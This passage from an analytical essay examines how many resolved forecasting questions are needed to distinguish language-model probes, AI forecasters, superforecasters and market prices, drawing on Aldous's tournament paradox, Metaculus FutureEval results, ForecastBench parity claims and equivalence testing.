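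The tester may be able to rule out most rivals quickly. If the true candidate gives a probability of 0.9 and a rival gives 0.5, reaching a lead of 9.93 nats takes about 27 questions on average. If the rival gives 0.8, it takes about 270. The tester can discard candidates as they fall too far behind, then choose new questions on which the remaining ones disagree.

The number of candidates still matters indirectly, because a longer list is more likely to include a very close rival. This is a problem if the two candidates agree on the resolved questions but differ on the ones the tester cares about.

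### Why the top scorer may not be the best

Choosing whichever candidate has the best score, without requiring a clear lead, becomes much less reliable as the number of candidates grows. Aldous (2021), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated this in a tournament with 300 contestants and 100 questions, using the Brier score. The true chances were 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, with ten questions at each. Each contestant was assigned an error size between 0 and 0.3, and on each question gave a probability that was randomly too high or too low by that amount.

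In a contest between two forecasters, the more accurate one usually won. A perfect forecaster beat one with an error of 0.1 in 87% of tournaments, and a forecaster with an error of 0.1 beat one with an error of 0.15 in 78%. When all 300 competed, however, the winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate, and the very best forecasters never won.

The reason is that the best forecasters gave almost the same probabilities and so got almost the same score. Less accurate contestants did worse on average, but their scores varied more, and there were so many of them that a few happened to err toward the actual outcomes.

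Aldous explains this with 100 events that each have a 50% chance. A perfect forecaster gives 0.5 every time and always scores 25 in total, where lower is better. As in MacKay's calculation, a single rival who misses by 0.1 seldom wins, but against ten rivals who each give 0.4 or 0.6 at random, the perfect forecaster would come first only about 20% of the time. Forecasters who give 0.3 or 0.7 average 29, with a standard deviation of about 2, so a few among hundreds could score around 23 by luck.

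The paradox depends on some contestants being nearly perfect. When Aldous raised the range of errors to between 0.15 and 0.45, more accurate contestants were again more likely to win, though the winner was still often not among the very best. Aldous also assumes that contestants make independent errors, but notes that real forecasters work from the same evidence and probably make many of the same mistakes. Probes trained on the same model may also share errors, which would leave fewer chances for one of them to win by luck.

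More questions solve the problem. In the example with even odds, suppose the perfect forecaster faces 1,023 rivals who each miss by 0.1 at random. The perfect forecaster would finish first at least 95% of the time after about 1,500 questions, compared with 271 questions against one rival. It needs more than five times as many because it has to beat every rival at once. By contrast, the significance test in the table has 80% power against each rival separately.

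A tester with only 100 resolved questions should therefore treat the leading candidates as a shortlist and compare them again on new questions. The winner's first score probably includes some good luck, so the new questions also give a fairer estimate of its accuracy. Human tournaments suggest this can work. In research Aldous cites, organizers put the top performers into elite teams each year, and these superforecasters remained accurate over hundreds of later questions.

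## What contests between AI and human forecasters have been able to separate

Contests between AI systems and human forecasters are the closest real test of the method. Both sides answer questions before anyone knows the answers, and the organizers then compare their scores. About a hundred questions were enough to tell the two sides apart when the AI systems were well behind, but too few when the AI systems came close to the best humans.

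Two features of one model would probably be harder to tell apart than a human forecaster and an AI system. People and AI systems find different information and reason about it differently, whereas two features come from the same activations, so their answers are likely to differ less. Contestants also state probabilities, while a tester has to recalibrate a probe's outputs before scoring them. Comparing features is easier in one respect, because a tester can keep the model fixed, while developers may change their systems in the middle of a contest.

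### The Metaculus tournaments

In Metaculus's FutureEval tournaments, a team of ten professional forecasters, the Pros, competes against a team of ten bots, which are AI systems that research and answer questions on their own. In spring 2026, the teams answered the same 99 questions, 63 of them yes-or-no, and the bots could not see the Pros' forecasts. On yes-or-no questions, a team's forecast was the median of its members' probabilities.

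Metaculus chose the bot team from 173 entrants based on their scores on questions the Pros didn't answer, so that no bot could make the team through luck on the 99 shared questions.

The score for a question is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two teams' probabilities for the actual outcome. One point on a yes-or-no question is therefore 0.01 nats of evidence. The table shows the Pros' average lead per question.

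| Tournament | Pros' average lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 | 0.7 to 21.8 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 | −1.0 to 18.8 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 | 7.0 to 28.3 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.03 | 11.41 to 28.63 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 | −2.37 to 4.87 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 | about −6 to 6.5 |

The Pros clearly won the tournament in the second quarter of 2025, which had 93 questions, and Metaculus gives a p-value of 0.00001. The spring 2026 tournament had slightly more questions, but its result was unclear.

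The intervals show why. The spring interval extends 3.62 points on either side of the average, or 1.98 standard errors, so the standard error is about 1.8 points. Multiplying by √99 gives a standard deviation of about 18 points per question. For a significance test with 80% power to detect a true gap of 1.25 points, the usual formula then gives

n = 7.85 × 18.15² / 1.25² ≈ 1,650 questions

That is about 17 tournaments of the same size. The same calculation for the second quarter of 2025 gives a standard deviation of about 42 points, but the gap was so large that about 35 questions would have been enough. Between the two tournaments, the gap shrank to a sixteenth of its size, while the standard deviation fell by only a little more than half.

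On the 63 yes-or-no questions in spring 2026, the Pros led by an average of 2.51 points, which adds up to a weight of evidence of 1.58 nats. If one of the teams gave the true probabilities, and each was equally likely beforehand to be that team, the odds that it was the Pros would be about 5 to 1, well short of 20 to 1.

In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports a lead of only 0.26 points for the Pros, with a two-sided p-value of 0.935. This is closer to a tie than the spring result, but the estimate is less precise. The p-value implies that the lead was about 0.08 standard errors, so the standard error was about 3.2 points. The approximate interval in the table is based on this figure. A true lead of 5 points for the Pros would fit the summer result, though it lies just outside the spring interval. Combining the two tournaments gives the Pros a lead of about 1.0 points,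 with an interval from −2.1 to 4.1.

The tournaments show that bots improved. The Pros' lead fell by 18.8 points between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026, about four times the standard error of that change. The earlier results don't show a steady trend. Metaculus points out that a constant true gap of 15 points would fit all four of them.

### Winning more questions than the other side

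In spring 2026, the Pros outscored the bots on 64% of the questions. If the forecasts had been yes-or-no answers, and the Pros had been right on 63 of 99 questions that only one side got right, a sign test would give a p-value of about 0.009, a clearly significant result. But the average scores did not clearly differ, because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

The average is a better guide to accuracy because, when forecasters give probabilities, counting wins favors the more confident one. Suppose one forecaster gives 0.9, another gives 0.8, and the events happen 80% of the time. The first forecaster wins 80% of the questions, even though the second gives the right probability. The 64% is therefore not good evidence that the Pros were more accurate, and a tester comparing graded answers should not count wins either.

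Individual rankings can also seem more decisive than they are. Nine of the ten Pros finished above every bot in the spring, and four of the ten did in the summer, but these results were not independent because the Pros answered the same questions and could read one another's forecasts and comments. Individual bots were also weaker than teams of bots. In the spring, the top bot trailed the Pro team by 4.5 points, while teams of two to ten bots trailed it by about 2.

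### Parity on ForecastBench

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters instead of Metaculus's Pros. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* described several AI systems as statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The institute tested the hypothesis that each system was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. The one-sided p-values were 0.41 for the leading system, from Cassi AI; 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI; and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind.

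A p-value of 0.41 means that if the two sides were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the tested direction 41% of the time. It is not the probability that they are equally accurate.

The two sides also answered different questions. The superforecasters made their forecasts once, in July 2024, while AI systems keep answering new questions. For questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, the benchmark adjusts for this by subtracting the market's Brier score on each question from the forecaster's. It then compares how the superforecasters did relative to the market in 2024 with how an AI system did relative to the market on later questions.

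By Dominus's figures, Cassi led the market by 0.0220 and the superforecasters, on 57 questions, led it by 0.0173, a difference of 0.0047 in Cassi's favor. The two leads come from separate sets of questions, so the difference includes the uncertainty in both, and its 95% interval runs from about −0.020 to 0.029. Cassi could therefore be better or worse than the superforecasters by more than the superforecasters' lead over the market.

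More AI forecasts can't narrow the interval for the superforecasters' own lead over the market price, which runs from 0.0016 to 0.0354. It will stay about that wide unless more of their old questions resolve or they answer new ones. Even if we knew an AI system's lead exactly, the test could not separate it from theirs if it fell within that range. Such a system could be hardly better than the market price, or it could have cut the market's average Brier score of 0.077 by nearly half.

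The comparison is more precise on the benchmark's other questions, which software generates from data such as stock prices and economic statistics. The superforecasters have 521 resolved forecasts of this kind, and in July, 17 AI entries ranked above them on a preliminary leaderboard that uses only these questions. Early rankings can change, though. Good Judgment noted that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on that leaderboard in March 2026, but three had fallen below them by April as more questions resolved.

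The institute says that the results fit parity better than AI superiority, and that the comparison with 2024 becomes less reliable over time. It announced a new superforecaster round for fall 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December.

### Why "statistically indistinguishable" does not mean equal

Two forecasters are statistically indistinguishable when a test fails to find a significant difference between them, either because they are almost equally good or because the test had too few questions. Suppose the true gap between people and bots in the second quarter of 2025 was 20 points in the people's favor. With only ten questions instead of 93, that tournament would have failed to find a significant difference more than half the time.

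It is easy to miss this distinction when citing someone else's result. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, cites the ForecastBench announcement, among other evidence, for the claim that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance". The claim may be true, but a failure to find a difference doesn't establish it. In the more careful *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, thinks AI forecasters are now close to the best humans but regards recent tournaments as more like exhibitions than strict head-to-head tests.

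An *equivalence test* can show that two forecasters are about equally good. The tester decides beforehand how large a gap would matter, then checks whether the data rule out a gap that large in either direction. At the usual 5% level, they do if the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely within the chosen limits.

For spring 2026, the 90% interval runs from a 4.3-point lead for the Pros to a 1.8-point lead for the bots. The tournament therefore showed that the gap was smaller than about 4.3 points, but not that it was smaller than 2. If the teams were exactly equal and the standard deviation stayed at 18 points, it would take about 700 questions to show with 80% power that the gap was below 2 points, and about 2,800 to show that it was below 1.

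The same applies to truth candidates. If two of them are indistinguishable after 100 questions, the tester has learned that neither is far better, but the choice between them may still matter.

### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticized the parity announcement soon after it appeared. The company sells forecasts, so it has a financial interest in whether AI has reached parity, but some of its objections are sound.

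Good Judgment's main complaint is that ForecastBench compares improving AI systems with a human result from 2024. It also says that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although earlier research found that teams do better than individuals. If so, the benchmark may understate what superforecasters can do under good conditions. This also matters for a consensus candidate, because forecasts from people working alone are a different target from a team's forecasts after discussion.

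Good Judgment also objects that nobody has examined whether the leading AI systems are simply using market prices. But copying prices could have helped the superforecasters too. Dominus found that the human version of the benchmark included the market price for all 90 market questions, and that some superforecasters referred to it in their explanations.

Ordinary language models forecast much better when they are shown the market price. ForecastBench ran some models on identical questions with and without it. On the Brier Index, where always answering 50% scores 50, they scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.93, so the models' changes to it lowered their score on average.

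Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test that raises the same issue. An AI system matched the market on the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions, but when explaining one forecast, it wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Such a system is close to a consensus candidate, so its matching the market tells us little about how well it could forecast independently.

Good Judgment says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. In its example, from September 2025, they put the chance of a rate cut at 100%, while the market's figure was in the low 90s. If that figure was 92%, their correct forecast provided 0.08 nats of evidence in their favor. At that rate, reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about 36 decisions, or more than four years at eight meetings a year.

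Good Judgment's own contest with a market was also small. Its *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares forecasts for 16 races on the day before the election. The superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.086 and Polymarket had 0.101, assuming that Mary Peltola won in Alaska, where the count was unfinished. The superforecasters would also have been ahead if she lost.

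Most of that lead depended on one race. In Iowa, the superforecasters gave the Democrat a 52% chance and Polymarket gave him 43%, and he won. If he had lost, the superforecasters' lead would have fallen from 0.015 to about 0.004. They were also more confident than Polymarket in the Democrats who won in Ohio, Michigan and Kansas. These four races account for about four-fifths of the lead. Because the outcomes are related, the 16 races provide less evidence than 16 independent questions would.

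### Testing 527 forecasters against the market

Comparing an AI system with superforecasters doesn't show whether either forecasts better than the market. Dominus compared the market with 527 ForecastBench entries that each had at least 50 resolved market questions. After correction for the number of tests, 442 entries were significantly worse and none was significantly better.

Without the correction, Cassi and the superforecasters both beat the market, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. About 90 entries had results consistent with no true difference from the market. Two of them appeared significantly better, about as many as we would expect by luck if none really was.

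Dominus argues that the uncorrected p-values are still meaningful because other people had singled out Cassi and the superforecasters before this analysis. The argument works well for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human reference from the start. It is weaker for Cassi, which the Forecasting Research Institute singled out because it had already reached the top. Dominus's data, collected less than a month later, probably included most of the same resolved questions, so some of Cassi's lead could be the luck that brought it to the institute's attention. Its performance on new questions would be better evidence.

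Correcting for 527 tests makes a small real advantage harder to detect, so an entry may have an advantage even if no winner is found after the correction.

The benchmark's published scores can also change when nobody's forecasts do. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6 in four months, although their lead over the market stayed at 0.0173. The index includes the average difficulty of all the market questions, which had risen by 37%. The difference between two forecasters' scores is therefore a better basis for comparison than an index calculated on different dates.

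### How much forecasters add to the market price

A forecaster can be less accurate than the market and still have information that the market price lacks. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* checks for this with an encompassing test, which measures how much the fit improves when the forecast is added to the price. The paper covers 370,972 forecasts by language models on ForecastBench between July 2024 and May 2026.

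| Forecasters | Information added per question | Average number of questions to reach 3 nats |
|---|---|---|
| Language models in the benchmark's regular tests | 0.0012 nats | 2,500 |
| AI systems with research tools, from outside teams | 0.0040 nats | 750 |
| Superforecasters | 0.091 nats | 33 |

The last column shows how many questions it would take, on average, to reach odds of 20 to 1 that the combination is better than the price alone. A significance test with 80% power would need about five times as many. If a model's own belief added as little to human consensus as these language models added to the market price, telling that belief apart from the consensus would take thousands of typical questions.

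The superforecasters' figure is much less certain than it appears in the table. It comes from 23 people who answered 56 different questions between them in a single round. On the same 56 questions, the language models' contribution was slightly negative, and the gap between the two groups was 0.087 nats. But the gap's 95% interval is 0.004 to 0.177 nats. Dividing 3 nats by the ends of that interval gives a range of 17 to 750 questions.

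Even the superforecasters' lead over the market on Brier scores depends on which market price is used. In the preprint, the median superforecaster forecast scored 0.087 and the market 0.131, a lead of 0.044, while Dominus found a lead of 0.017 on almost the same questions. The leads probably differ because Dominus used the price on the day forecasts were due, while the preprint used the price the forecasters saw, which didn't reflect the last ten days of news.

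The figure for language models is an average over 342 combinations of model and prompt. Many of these were weak, but a few could still be useful. The average did not rise between 2024 and 2026, even though the later models included versions of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. But most of the models answered from a prompt, without doing the research that specialized systems do.

Those specialized systems added more than three times as much, but the evidence is fragile because their average falls to almost zero without their best round. Vaticinus Research therefore treats the idea that research adds information as a hypothesis. It also says its findings do not refute the approach behind the AIA Forecaster, an AI system that uses the market as a baseline and measures a model's value by the information it adds when combined with market prices. Cassi's lead over the market also suggests that the low average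 for language models doesn't apply to every AI system.

### Comparing similar AI systems

Comparisons between similar AI systems are closer to the problem of choosing between truth candidates. In the spring 2026 Metaculus tournament, 297 questions were not enough to separate the top ten bots from one another. Their average scores ranged from 13.2 to 18.9, and their 95% intervals averaged about 8.5 points wide.

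Metaculus also ran eight pairs of bots that used the same model and prompt but different amounts of reasoning. The version that reasoned more scored better in all eight pairs. If more reasoning made no difference and the pairs were independent, this would have a 1 in 256 chance of happening. The pairs were not fully independent, because all the bots answered the same questions, so one unusual set of outcomes could have favored several pairs at once. A tester could still use this approach to compare a belief candidate with a consensus candidate in several models, preferably with different questions for each.

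Like truth candidates, the models in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* answered without searching for news. On about 1,500 questions that resolved after mid-2025, Claude Opus 4.6 had a Brier score 0.009 worse than the older Opus 4.1, a significant difference. On about 1,150 questions, a difference of 0.004 between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 was not significant. If both pairs had the same standard deviation, detecting a gap of 0.004 would take about five times as many questions as detecting one of 0.009.
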